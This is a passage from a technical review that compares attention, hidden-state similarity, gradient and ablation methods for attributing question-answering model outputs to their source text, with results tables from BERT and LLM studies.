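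That judgement comes from looking at heatmaps of one example. Captum doesn't calculate how far the methods agree or remove words to see whether the answer changes. A link between "what" and "it" makes sense to a reader, which is evidence that the explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

### Which attention links does BERT need?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, studied only attention and tested whether BERT needs the links that stand out in such heatmaps. Their ordinary BERT model gave exactly the right answer to 80.7% of SQuAD questions, compared with 80.6% for a model trained with the diagonal blocked. Blocking the classification token or either of the two separators changed the score by less than 0.2 percentage points, and blocking all three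 lowered it to 79.0%. This supports the caution about these high weights in Captum, but a model trained without certain links can learn to use others, so an ordinary BERT may still rely on them.

Cui and colleagues also divided attention into four groups, according to whether the attending position and the position it attends to are in the question or the passage. The table shows the percentage of SQuAD answers that were exactly right after they blocked each group.

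| Blocked attention | Blocked during training | Blocked after training | Only the ten highest weights blocked, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question drawing on question | 76.4 | 40.5 | 65.3 |
| Question drawing on passage | 79.9 | 77.5 | 79.7 |
| Passage drawing on question | 12.8 | 4.4 | 45.8 |
| Passage drawing on passage | 34.4 | 6.9 | 78.4 |

The model almost stops working when passage positions cannot attend to the question. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because passages are much longer than questions, so far more positions lose access to the other part of the input. A more direct reason is that BERT calculates its start and end scores from the hidden states of passage tokens, which receive little or no information about the question without this attention.

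The last row shows that highlighting the strongest links within a passage can mislead. The model needs those links as a group, but blocking the ten with the highest weights lowers performance by only about two percentage points. Where the passage draws on the question, blocking ten of the highest weights lowers it by 35 points. Cui and colleagues therefore call attention a "conditional explanation", one that depends on which part of the attention matrix a researcher reads.

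In one example, the passage describes a red book on a desk and a green pen on a chair, and the question is where the pen is. In the last layer, "where" attends to both "on the desk" and "on the chair". Someone looking only at that word's attention would find two candidate answers and no reason to prefer the chair.

### Predicting what happens when the text changes

An attribution should help someone predict how a model will respond to a different text. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, tested whether attributions do this for RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT but was trained for longer. They compared Integrated Gradients with two methods that use gradients with respect to attention weights, but did not test raw attention weights.

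Their first test used 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. One question is "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?", and the context describes one man as German and the other as French. The researchers made four versions of the context, one for each combination of the two nationalities. If the model's answer changed in any version, they concluded that it was comparing the nationalities. To predict from an attribution whether the answer would change, they used only the original text. They added up the scores of the two nationality words and predicted a change if the total was above a threshold.

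Another question was whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to "documentary" in both descriptions, as if the model had compared them. But the model still answered "yes" when the researchers replaced either or both words with "romance". Their own attention-based method gave these words little importance, which looked less sensible but matched the model's behaviour better.

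The second test used 50 "bridge" questions, where one fact leads to another. One asks what the IFFHS, a football organisation, voted the father of Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The researchers added sentences that fit only the main part of the question, such as one about Robert Lewandowski being voted the world's best striker, which could mislead a model that ignores "the father of Kasper Schmeichel". They predicted whether a model would be misled from the share of the question's total importance that went to its main part.

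The third test used 276 SQuAD questions with misleading sentences from an earlier study. Here the prediction was based on the importance of names and numbers in the question, because a model that uses them should be harder to mislead.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the AUC in brackets. The AUC is the percentage chance that a method scores a random case with one outcome above a random case with the other, so 50 is no better than guessing. SHAP resembles LIME but bases its weighting on Shapley values. DiffMask, which De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), learns which words it can hide without changing the model's output.

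| Method | Yes/no | Bridge | Misleading sentences in SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| The model's confidence | 64.0 (49.8) | 66.0 (65.9) | 58.3 (57.8) |
| LIME | 72.0 (73.6) | 74.0 (71.4) | 67.7 (68.3) |
| SHAP | 72.0 (70.5) | 76.0 (75.0) | 65.9 (68.3) |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 (75.2) | 72.0 (77.9) | 61.6 (61.1) |
| DiffMask | 66.0 (60.2) | 68.0 (62.3) | 57.6 (53.6) |
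| Attention attribution | 66.0 (63.6) | 72.0 (79.1) | 69.4 (72.5) |
| Attention attribution, one layer at a time | 84.0 (87.9) | 78.0 (81.7) | 70.0 (72.1) |

The existing attention method did worse than Integrated Gradients on yes/no questions, about equally well on bridge questions and better on SQuAD. Ye and colleagues' layer-by-layer version had the highest accuracy in all three tests. It made 42 correct predictions on the yes/no questions, compared with 36 for Integrated Gradients, and 39 compared with 36 on the bridge questions, where the difference in AUC was not statistically significant. All the accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each method's threshold to give the best result on the same examples.

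The two attention methods also score pairs of words, while Integrated Gradients scores words one at a time. Ye and colleagues think this explains much of their advantage, since reading comprehension depends on matching the question with the context. But scoring pairs isn't enough by itself, since Archipelago, which does so without using attention, predicted only 56% of the yes/no outcomes correctly.

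The study compares each method with the model's behaviour but not with the other methods, so Integrated Gradients and the layer-by-layer method could have made the same prediction for anywhere from 56% to 88% of the yes/no questions.

None of the methods could account for every influence on the model's answer. Changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the answer, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a bias towards certain positions. Scores for words can't reveal this bias. Captum's separate scores for position vectors might, but Ye and colleagues did not test them.

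### Human evidence and ablation

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared attention and gradients in the same model, using human annotations and ablation. One of its datasets, MultiRC, has questions that require several sentences of a passage, and the model judges whether each proposed answer is true. The model passes BERT's output through an LSTM and then a separate attention layer, so the attention scores come from that layer, not from the heads inside BERT.

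Attention matched the human annotations slightly better than gradients did. On a measure of how highly each method ranks the words that people marked, attention scored 0.244, gradients 0.224 and random scores 0.186. Gradients did better when the researchers removed the top-ranked words, where a larger fall in the probability of the model's answer is better. The average fall was 0.077 for gradients, 0.036 for attention and 0.029 for random words. When the researchers kept only the top-ranked words, where a smaller fall is better, attention did slightly better, at 0.052 compared with 0.064 for gradients.

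These small differences fit DeYoung and colleagues' wider conclusion that attention tends to be more plausible and gradients more faithful, but the MultiRC results alone would only weakly support it. A high ablation score also doesn't prove that an explanation is good. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a procedure that detects when a text has been cut down for the test. This raised a combined score for these two ablation tests on MultiRC from 0.04 to 0.48, while the model's task performance barely changed (from 71.4 to 70.7).

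### From question words to answer words

Several studies followed one type of score through BERT's layers. Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, applied Integrated Gradients to the input of each layer and looked at the five highest-scoring passage words. From the first layer to the last, fewer of these words also appeared in the question and more were part of the answer. On SQuAD, the share of question words fell from 22.9% to 12.0%, the share of answer words rose from 27.0% to 34.6%, and the share of words within five positions of the answer rose from 9.5% to 13.7%. On DuoRC, which has longer passages, the share of question words fell from 17.9% to 6.0% and the share of answer words rose from 35.1% to 44.4%.

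They concluded that the early layers connect the question with the passage and the later ones focus on the answer and the words around it. An unofficial replication, *MLRC 2020 Towards Interpreting BERT for RCQA*, which the reproducibility challenge rejected, confirmed only part of this. The share of question words again fell in later layers on both datasets, from 22.5% to 10.4% on SQuAD. But the share of words near the answer stayed at about a third on SQuAD, and on DuoRC answer words made up only about 12% of the top five in every layer. The team processed DuoRC differently and used fewer examples, which may explain some of the difference.

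Ramnath and colleagues found that, for "how many" and "how much" questions, BERT's later layers gave high scores to more of the numbers in a passage. For one question, about how many Super Bowl appearances the Broncos have made, these layers gave high scores to the irrelevant "four" and "second" as well as to the answer, "eight". Across such questions in SQuAD, the share of a passage's numbers that reached the top five scores rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last, yet the model gave exactly the right answer 87% of the time. The model may be comparing rival answers in these layers. The scores can't confirm this because the researchers used the length of each word's attribution vector, which doesn't show whether a number counted for or against the answer.

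Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019), in *Whatcha lookin' at?*, separated positive and negative scores in a DeepLIFT analysis of BERT. Their worked example is the question "When did Beyonce start becoming popular?", with the answer "late 1990s". Across the layers, high scores went first to the separators, then to punctuation, and later to words related to the question. "Beyonce" had a high score up to layer 4, lost it in layer 5, and regained it near the end. At the output, only the answer words scored highly. They call these scores "attention", but the scores are DeepLIFT contributions, and they don't compare them with attention weights. One example also can't show that BERT usually follows this sequence.

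Attribution scores concentrate on the answer at the output partly because of BERT's design. A token's start score depends only on that token's final hidden state, so its gradient with respect to every other token's final hidden state is zero, even if the model needed the whole passage to produce the one it used. Attribution scores from the last layers therefore show where the answer is but little about how the model found it.

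Hidden states show a similar progression. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) plotted these states in two dimensions for models trained on SQuAD, HotpotQA and bAbI. They presented this as an alternative to studying attention but did not compare the two. *VisBERT* (2020), which presents a tool for exploring such plots, describes question tokens forming clusters with the supporting facts in the third quarter of the layers. In the last layers, these clusters break up and the answer tokens move away from the other tokens. If this pattern is general, hidden-state similarity should be more useful for finding supporting facts before the last layers. However, the evidence is mostly visual, and the plots group facts with the question, whereas hidden-state similarity compares them with the answer.

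### The answer and the words that support it

An attribution may highlight the answer itself, words that support it, and rival answers. De Cao and colleagues show how methods differ in which of these they highlight, using the Broncos question and the larger BERT. One method, which searches for the smallest set of words that preserves the model's output, kept little more than the answer, "Stanford University". Two methods that add noise to words instead of deleting them also assigned most of the attribution to the answer.

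De Cao and colleagues regard these attributions as misleading. A model that receives only "Stanford University" will select those words as its answer, but this doesn't mean that it ignored the rest when it had the full passage. They call this error "hindsight bias". DiffMask tries to avoid it by using the model's hidden states to predict which words can be masked, instead of searching each time for the smallest input that gives the same answer. It kept the question words, "practice" in both sentences, and the names of all the possible places. It could discard "Santa Clara Marriott" only after 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers.

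This is a more detailed account of how the model might choose between candidates, but no known correct attribution exists to check it against. DiffMask was also a poor predictor in Ye and colleagues' tests, partly because it gave high scores to too many words. De Cao and colleagues compare DiffMask with raw attention only for sentiment analysis, so they don't directly test attention for question answering.

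They also found no clear pattern in the Integrated Gradients scores for the Broncos question, and suspect that an all-zero baseline is unsuitable for word embeddings. Ramnath and colleagues used the same baseline and found many answer words near the top of the ranking. The two findings are compatible, since about two thirds of the top five words in Ramnath and colleagues' SQuAD results still lay outside the answer.

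In a second paper, *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) compared Integrated Gradients with human-marked evidence for 500 SQuAD questions. They removed passage words in order of importance until the model's answer became wrong, and treated the removed words as the model's rationale. The annotators were told not to mark only the answer.

The abstract reports that about 40–80% of the words in the models' rationales were also in the human ones (precision), and that the models' rationales included 6–19% of the human words (recall). The paper's detailed results don't match either range:

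| Model | Precision with answer (%) | Recall with answer (%) | Precision without answer (%) | Recall without answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 5.1 |
| BiDAF | 85.8 | 19.8 | 29.4 | 8.7 |
| DCN | 65.1 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 14.4 |
| QANet | 83.1 | 19.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 |

BiDAF, DCN and QANet are reading models that do not use BERT. In the paper's text, precision falls by roughly 10–20% when the answer is left out, but in the table it falls by 42 to 72 percentage points. The table's figures are the better guide, and they support the paper's main point more strongly than its abstract does. BERT's near-perfect precision comes almost entirely from the answer words.

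When the question was what Marie Curie was the first female recipient of, the annotators marked her name, the phrase "first female recipient" and the prize, while BERT's rationale was just "Nobel Prize". Ramnath and colleagues conclude that applying existing attribution methods to BERT doesn't produce meaningful rationales.

The low recall reflects the stopping rule as much as it reflects BERT or Integrated Gradients. A span model can't give the right answer once that answer is gone from the passage, so removing a top-ranked answer word usually ends the search before it reaches any supporting words. Even a model that used every relevant word could end up with a two-word rationale.

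The same problem affects comparisons between attention and embeddings. In a made-up example, suppose one method's top four words for the Broncos question are "Stanford", "University", "Broncos" and "practiced", and another's are "Stanford", "University", "San" and "Jose". Their overlap is 50%, but it comes entirely from the answer, which readers can already see in the model's output. Without the answer the overlap is zero, because the first method's remaining words justify the answer and the second's are part of a rival answer. Researchers can therefore measure agreement a second time with the answer span removed. They should keep the span when the answer occurs more than once, because then it matters which occurrence each method selects.

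Comparing whole sentences hides the difference between the methods if the answer and its support are in the same sentence, as they often are in SQuAD. The methods can still differ if the evidence is spread across sentences. In a bAbI example from van Aken and colleagues, answering "What is Emily afraid of?" with "cats" requires two sentences, "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats". Two methods could both rank the second sentence first, while only one of them identifies the sentence about Emily.

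### Large language models

Some recent work suggests that attention in large language models can identify supporting facts as well as answers. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) selected attention heads that focus on "bridging" clues, the facts that connect one step of a HotpotQA-style question to the next. In two examples, one head in layer 23 attended to the same clue from several question words, even when the context contained similar names. Because the paper selected this head for that behavior, the examples don't show how attention behaves in general. They also don't compare attention with embeddings.

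Basu and colleagues found that their attention-based method became less accurate when a question needed more pieces of evidence. For Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, the average F1 score fell from 0.59 for questions with one step to 0.43 for those with five, although few questions had many steps. They suggest that using multi-step questions to choose the attention heads would improve the results.

When Llama-3-8B answered from memory instead of using the context, the head used for attribution still put more attention on the place in the context where the answer had been altered. As with BERT, a method can find the right location without showing that the model's answer depended on it.

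## Do attention and embeddings find the same passage in large language models?

In the main direct comparison on question answering, attention and hidden-state similarity picked the passage that people had labelled as the source about equally often. But they may have succeeded on different answers, and none of the studies that compare them measures how often they pick the same passage.

### Attention against hidden-state similarity

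Ding and colleagues ran an attention method, a hidden-state method and a gradient method on the same two datasets, using Qwen2 7B and Llama 2 7B. Each method has to find the source of a given span of an answer. QuoteSum has 1,319 questions with 4.6 spans each on average, and the source is one of about three passages. Verifiability-Granular has 197 questions with about 236 spans in total, and the source is one of about 69 sentences. Guessing would find the source roughly 30% of the time on QuoteSum and 1–2% of the time on Verifiability-Granular.

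The attention weights come from the layer just above the hidden states, but the two methods combine the tokens of a span differently. The attention method pools the best matches for each answer token, which Ding and colleagues call "union", while the standard similarity method averages the span's hidden states before comparing them. Ding and colleagues also tested hidden-state similarity with union, which is a fairer comparison with attention. The table gives the percentage of spans for which each method found the labelled source.

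| Method | QuoteSum, Qwen2 | Verifiability-Granular, Qwen2 | QuoteSum, Llama 2 | Verifiability-Granular, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, union | 79.4 | 70.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Hidden-state similarity, averaged | 80.4 | 67.1 | 77.1 | 64.5 |
| Hidden-state similarity, union | 80.0 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 65.3 |
| Gradient saliency | 71.3 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 59.0 |
| Attention, union, with parsing | 93.3 | 84.6 | 94.0 | 78.2 |
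| Hidden-state similarity, union, with parsing | 89.4 | 81.9 | 88.6 | 80.3 |
| Hidden-state similarity, averaged, with parsing | 79.3 | 62.8 | 72.2 | 60.7 |

With Qwen2, attention scored one point below averaged similarity on QuoteSum and 3.8 points (about nine spans) above it on Verifiability-Granular. When both methods used union, similarity scored slightly higher on both datasets with Qwen2, and attention scored slightly higher on both with Llama 2. Gradient saliency scored 3 to 9 points below both methods throughout.

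Ding and colleagues conclude that attention is more effective than hidden-state similarity in most cases. Counting the results with and without parsing (explained below), attention scores higher in five of the eight comparisons in which both methods use union. This narrow lead depends on how hidden-state similarity is implemented. For Llama 2, Phukan and colleagues had originally reported similarity scores of 87.5% and 77.3% on the two datasets, but Ding and colleagues got 77.1% and 64.5% when they ran the method themselves. With the original scores, similarity would beat plain attention on both datasets. Xiao and colleagues also got lower scores than the original paper on QuoteSum, with 80.7% instead of 90.0% for Mistral 7B and 75.6% instead of 89.2% for Yi-6B. Ding and colleagues used a fixed window of eight tokens, while the original method tries several lengths, which may partly explain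 their lower scores.

The benchmarks may also favour hidden-state similarity because, according to Ding and colleagues, a model used it to select the answer spans. Spans without a close match in the context would be less likely to be included. Most of the spans are also verbatim copies, so the results may not hold for paraphrased answers. Ding and colleagues suggest collecting spans that users choose themselves. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) have since defined such a task, Localized Attribution Queries, in which the user selects part of a generated text and the system has to find its source.

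Another experiment shows that neither method needs the answer and the passage to share words. Ding and colleagues translated the answers into Chinese and left the passages in English. With Qwen2, attention found the source of 76.0% of QuoteSum spans, and averaged similarity found the source of 76.1%. On Verifiability-Granular, attention found 65.3% and averaged similarity found 61.6%.

### Adding the rest of the fact

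The largest improvement in these tests came from changing which answer words the method looked up. For example, in the answer "The company earned one million dollars in 2012 and two million in 2013", a left-to-right model processes the word "one" before it reaches the year.

Ding and colleagues use dependency parsing, which maps the grammatical links between words, to add the missing details. Their method finds the nearest verb above "one" in the grammatical tree, "earned", and collects the words that depend on that verb. It drops "two million dollars" and "2013" because they belong to the parallel fact. It then adds the attribution scores of the remaining words to those of "one" to search for evidence about the whole fact.

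Parsing raised accuracy by 11.5 to 13.9 points for attention and by 8.5 to 15.0 points for hidden-state similarity with union. The two methods differed by at most 5.4 points under the same conditions. Accuracy therefore depended more on what the method looked up than on whether it used attention or hidden states.

Parsing made averaged similarity worse in all four settings, probably because averaging over more words makes the vector less specific. According to the paper's text, union does worse than averaging when there is no parsing, but in the paper's table union does better in three of four cases.

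Simpler ways of supplying the missing context helped less than parsing. When Ding and colleagues used the model's attention between answer words to choose which other words to include, Qwen2's accuracy rose to about 86% on QuoteSum and 78% on Verifiability-Granular, compared with 93.3% and 84.6% for parsing. Results were also worse than with parsing when they extended each span to the full sentence or took the scores from JinaBERT, a separate encoder.

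### How often could they choose the same passage?

Two methods with similar accuracy can choose quite different passages. At the accuracy rates in the Qwen2 results, attention would be right on 794 of 1,000 QuoteSum spans and averaged similarity on 804. If the methods never erred on the same span, both would be right on only 598 spans and they would disagree on the other 402. At the other extreme, both would be right on the same 794 spans and choose the same wrong passage for another 196, so they would agree on 990.

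If two methods have accuracies a and b, their agreement can be as low as a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and as high as 1 − |a − b|. Ding and colleagues do not report these ranges. The table below uses their accuracy figures for Qwen2 to give the lowest and highest possible percentage of spans on which each pair of methods chose the same source.

| Pair of methods | QuoteSum | Verifiability-Granular |
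|---|---|---|
| Attention and averaged similarity | 59.8–99.0 | 38.0–96.2 |
| Attention and gradient saliency | 50.7–91.9 | 35.4–93.6 |
| Averaged similarity and gradient saliency | 51.7–90.9 | 31.6–97.4 |
| Attention and similarity, both with union and parsing | 82.7–96.1 | 66.5–97.3 |

The results are consistent with plain attention and averaged similarity agreeing almost perfectly or disagreeing often. If the two methods made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on 64% to 68% of QuoteSum spans. The true figure is probably higher, because some spans are harder than others for any method.

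The last row is more informative because two methods that are both nearly always right must usually agree. With parsing, attention and hidden-state similarity chose the same passage for at least 82.7% of QuoteSum spans. This is the strongest evidence of agreement in these results, but the methods chose among about three passages, and the result doesn't show which words in the passage each method ranked highest.

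The same arithmetic shows that two embedding-based methods can disagree more often than attention and an embedding-based method do. In Xiao and colleagues' QuoteSum test, hidden-state similarity was about 30 points more accurate than a separate text encoder, so the two chose different passages for at least about 30% of the examples. Xiao and colleagues also tested both methods on 500 lists of random key-value pairs, where the task is to find the pair that an answer came from, which an ordinary text search would always do. Hidden-state similarity found the right pair 91.0% of the time with Llama-3-8B and 73.4% with Mistral 7B, while the encoder found it 57.8% of the time.

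These ranges are wide only because the studies report totals. If the studies also reported how often two methods chose the same correct passage and how often they chose the same wrong one, each range would become a single number.

### What happens when the chosen passage is removed

Ding and colleagues' removal test provides separate evidence that plain attention and hidden-state similarity sometimes choose different passages. They had the models write their own answers and picked out the tokens most sensitive to the context. For each token, they deleted the source a method had chosen and measured how far the token's log-probability fell. They also deleted each source in turn to find the largest possible fall. The table shows the average falls when Qwen2 both wrote the answers and supplied the attributions.

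| Source removed | QuoteSum | Verifiability-Granular |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Chosen by attention | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Chosen by gradient saliency | 5.70 | 3.47 |
| Chosen by averaged hidden-state similarity | 5.85 | 3.47 |
| Chosen by attention with parsing | 6.17 | 3.48 |
| Largest possible fall | 6.41 | 4.03 |

If the logarithms are natural, a fall of 4.08 divides the token's probability by about 59, a fall of 5.85 by about 350 and a fall of 6.17 by about 480.

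If attention and hidden-state similarity had always chosen the same passage, their average falls would be identical, but on QuoteSum they differ by 1.77. As a rough guide, if each disagreement put attention behind by the full 6.41, the methods would have disagreed on about 28% of the tokens. The real share could be higher or lower, because the gap varies from token to token and attention may sometimes have chosen the better passage.

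Plain attention does much worse than similarity here, although the two matched on the human labels. Target length may be one reason. The attention method discards isolated tokens, so a one-token target can leave it with no evidence, while the similarity method always returns a window of text. Parsing would solve this problem by adding more answer words to the search.

Gradient saliency shows the reverse pattern. It was nine points less accurate than averaged similarity on the QuoteSum labels but almost matched it in the removal test. Some of the passages it selected may have affected the model's answer even though the annotators had labelled a different source. But the two experiments use different answers, so individual choices can't be compared directly.

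Which model supplied the attribution made little difference. When Llama 2's hidden states were used to choose which passage to remove from Qwen2's context, the average fall on QuoteSum was 5.97, slightly more than the 5.85 with Qwen2's own hidden states. This supports using an open model to explain a closed one, but it also suggests that much of what these methods detect is a relationship between the answer and the text that any capable model would represent.

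The methods also differ when a system can cite several passages for one sentence. Ding and colleagues tested this on Qwen2's answers to ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. Attention-based citations had an F1 score of 56.1, compared with 42.9 for gradient saliency and 29.8 for averaged similarity. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from an internet forum, the scores were 33.6, 24.7 and 23.4. The methods must often have cited different sets of passages, but part of the difference in scores may come from the cut-offs. The attention and gradient methods cited every passage that scored above zero, while the similarity method used a much higher threshold.

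### Gradients and the documents behind an answer

The gradient method in these tests comes from *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The paper's full method, MIRAGE, first compares the model's predictions for each answer token with and without the documents, and keeps the tokens whose predictions change the most.

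For each of these tokens, MIRAGE finds the token that the model would have generated without the documents. It then scores each context embedding by how strongly it affects the difference between the two tokens' probabilities. The score is the length of the gradient vector, so it has no sign. MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring words. In the paper's illustration, the model writes "smaller" where it would otherwise have written "PC", and MIRAGE attributes the change to the word "few" in one of the documents.

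In the paper's test on questions in five languages, MIRAGE matched people's judgements of whether each document supported the answer 83.4% of the time with no tuning and 86.7% after tuning on 142 labelled examples. A much larger model trained to judge whether one text supports another reached 84.2% using machine translation. These figures cover only the 1,144 of 4,720 test questions for which the answering model reproduced the answer that people had judged.

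On ELI5, MIRAGE's citations had an F1 score of 45.6 with Zephyr, compared with 30.6 for the citations the model wrote itself. With Llama 2, the scores were 27.6 and 26.0. These citations were scored by another model, which checked whether the documents supported the answers, and the paper gives an example in which it was wrong. An answer about library alarms stated that entering a code prevents false alarms, but the cited document explained how to stop the siren after it had gone off. The answering model cited this document, which uses much the same words as the answer, and the scoring model accepted it, while MIRAGE cited nothing. When the answering model instead wrote about cancelling the alarm at the keypad, MIRAGE cited the document.

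This example illustrates the paper's objection to hidden-state similarity, that a passage can resemble the answer without having influenced it. In Ding and colleagues' removal test, however, deleting the passages chosen by similarity lowered the probability of the answer as much as deleting those chosen by gradients. When an answer is copied mostly verbatim, the text that most resembles it is usually the text the model used. The objection should matter more when several passages have similar wording or the model could answer without them, but neither paper tests those cases separately.

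### One attention head against an encoder and gradients

Basu and colleagues compared a single attention head with two embedding-based methods. To find the head, they built a set of 1,000 factual questions, each with a short text in which they replaced the true answer with a similar one. For example, a text might place Seattle's Space Needle in New York, so a model that answers "New York" must be using the text.

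Basu and colleagues then replaced the internal outputs of individual heads with those from an unrelated text and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. About ten heads accounted for almost all of the effect. One of them concentrated its attention on the answer's position in the text, and they used that head for attribution. Their method, AttnAttrib, takes the sentence that receives the head's highest attention weight for each answer token, ranks these sentences and returns the top ones. In Llama-3-8B, repeating the search with 200 questions instead of 1,000 produced almost the same heads.

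The sentence-encoder baseline chose the context sentence most similar to the generated answer. The gradient baseline chose the text around the context token with the largest gradient. AttnAttrib did better than both on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on NQ-Swap, a version in which the context contradicts well-known facts. It also did better on the simpler questions in HotpotQA, where Basu and colleagues report an F1 improvement of about 20%.

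The test setup somewhat favours attention. Basu and colleagues selected the head for its ability to locate copied answers and then tested it mostly on copied answers, but did nothing comparable for the encoder or the gradients. They also didn't test hidden-state similarity. The results therefore show that a well-chosen head can locate an answer more reliably than these two baselines, but not that attention generally outperforms embeddings.

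The head attributes answers less accurately when they contain no words for it to locate in the context. On comparison questions, its attributions had an F1 score of 0.14 when the model could answer only "yes" or "no", and 0.48 when the model also had to include supporting words from the context. A sentence encoder would face a similar problem, since the word "yes" is not particularly similar to any passage.

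### The choice of heads and layers

Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *RCSTAT*, show how much the choice of heads matters. They use attention scores from before the softmax, which can flatten moderate differences between tokens. For each head, they measure how far the scores for prompt tokens exceed those for tokens in the answer itself. Heads with a high value draw more on the prompt, and the method uses the 20 highest-ranked of the model's 1,024.

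| Heads used (Llama-3.1-8B) | QuoteSum accuracy (%) | Verifiability-Granular accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 90.5 | 77.9 |
| 20 highest-ranked | 93.9 | 79.4 |
| 20 lowest-ranked | 29.5 | 2.8 |

The lowest-ranked heads did little better than chance. By the same calculation as before, the highest- and lowest-ranked heads chose the same passage for at most 36% of QuoteSum spans and 23% of Verifiability-Granular spans. Attributions from different attention heads in one model can therefore disagree more than attention and hidden-state similarity do, even at the lowest estimate of their agreement on QuoteSum.

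Mahapatra and colleagues list hidden-state results of 87.5% to 90.0% on QuoteSum next to their own, but these come from the original paper, which used other models. The figures therefore don't show whether attention or similarity is better within one model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* handles the choice of heads differently, by learning from data how much weight to give each one.

Researchers also disagree about which layers to use. *AttnComp* (2025) measured how much attention each head gives to supporting sentences before the model starts its answer, in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, and found that heads in the middle layers were the most effective. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) compared each head's output with and without the most relevant sentence, and found that the most affected heads in Qwen2 1.5B were mostly in the higher layers. These findings are compatible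 if the middle layers find the relevant text and the higher layers use it to write the answer. In that case, attention in the middle layers may identify different sentences from attention in the higher layers. But accuracy stayed fairly stable across a range of layers in Ding and colleagues' tests, so the difference may be small when there are only a few passages to choose from.

### Longer documents, images and summaries

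Hidden-state similarity works less well on long documents. Xiao and colleagues tested it on 1,000 Natural Questions examples, where the context is a whole Wikipedia page and the method selects five sentences. Its F1 score was 0.178, compared with 0.094 for the text encoder. A method that removes random sets of sentences and models the effect on the answer reached 0.412, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the low scores. Xiao and colleagues did not test attention, so it is unknown whether it would have found the sentences that similarity missed.

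Researchers have also applied hidden-state similarity to questions about images. In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) average the hidden states of the answer tokens and compare the result with the hidden state of each image patch, using the model's middle layers. If no patch is similar to the answer, they treat the answer as probably unsupported. In one example, the model describes a person's hair as green when only the jacket is green. A simpler method accepts the answer because it only checks whether green appears anywhere in the image. The similarity method gives the answer a low score, since the hidden state links the colour to the jacket.

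With Qwen2-VL, this method detected unsupported answers better than the model's confidence did in six of seven question categories. The exception was counting, where the method's average precision was 0.889, compared with 0.956 for confidence. The paper doesn't compare similarity with attention.

*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) compares attention with other attribution methods on long documents with text and images. It selects attention heads by their causal effect. Existing methods did better than this approach on text alone, but one of them scored 0.064 lower in F1 on images and 0.061 lower on evidence that combined text and images. The best method for a text passage may therefore not be the best for a chart on the same page.

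The clearest recent result favoring attention over embedding similarity comes from summarization. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) traced the sentences of clinical summaries to their sources, using attention averaged over all layers and heads. Attention did better than embedding similarity on both text and images. For images, its F1 score was 82.3 with Qwen3-8B, while the embedding methods scored between 54 and 68. This is weak evidence about question answering, because a summary has to cover the main points of a text, whereas an answer may depend on one detail.

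### When the model answers from memory

All these comparisons are harder to interpret when the model doesn't need the context. Basu and colleagues created such cases by replacing the answer in each text with a dash. One text about Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, contains the phrase "Located in —". A model asked where the mountain is can still answer "Antarctica" from what it learned in training.

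The attribution head still attended strongly to the dash, which could not have supplied the word "Antarctica". A user who saw the sentence highlighted would wrongly conclude that the model took its answer from the text.

This attention normally had too little influence to determine the answer. When Basu and colleagues multiplied the highest attention scores on the context by ten in three important layers, the model answered from the context instead of from memory for 92% of these questions. Switching off the feed-forward components most involved in recall had the same effect for 68%.

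A sentence encoder could easily make the same mistake, because a sentence about the mountain's location resembles the answer whether or not it names the continent. Attention and embeddings would then agree on a passage the model had not used. Hidden-state similarity might avoid the error if no token in the text came close to "Antarctica", but Basu and colleagues did not test it.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, argue that there is still no reliable way to verify whether retrieved text determines what a model writes. They compare the model's internal representations with and without that text, and find signs that the model saw the material in training, which the output alone doesn't reveal. Their method can't establish whether a particular answer came from memory or from the retrieved text.

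## Which method finds the text that the answer depends on?

If attention highlights one sentence and hidden-state similarity highlights another, researchers can delete each in turn and rerun the model to see which deletion damages the answer more, as in Ding and colleagues' removal test. This method, called ablation, is a good independent check because it uses neither kind of score. But it can miss relevant text, and this matters more now that researchers use ablation results to train attribution methods as well as to test them.

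### Deleting one sentence at a time

Leave-one-out works for sentences as well as words. If p(a | C) is the probability of answer a given context C, the score of sentence s is

p(a | C) − p(a | C without s)

After each deletion, the model recalculates the probability of its original answer rather than writing a new one. A context of 50 sentences takes 51 forward passes, one for the full context and one for each deleted sentence.

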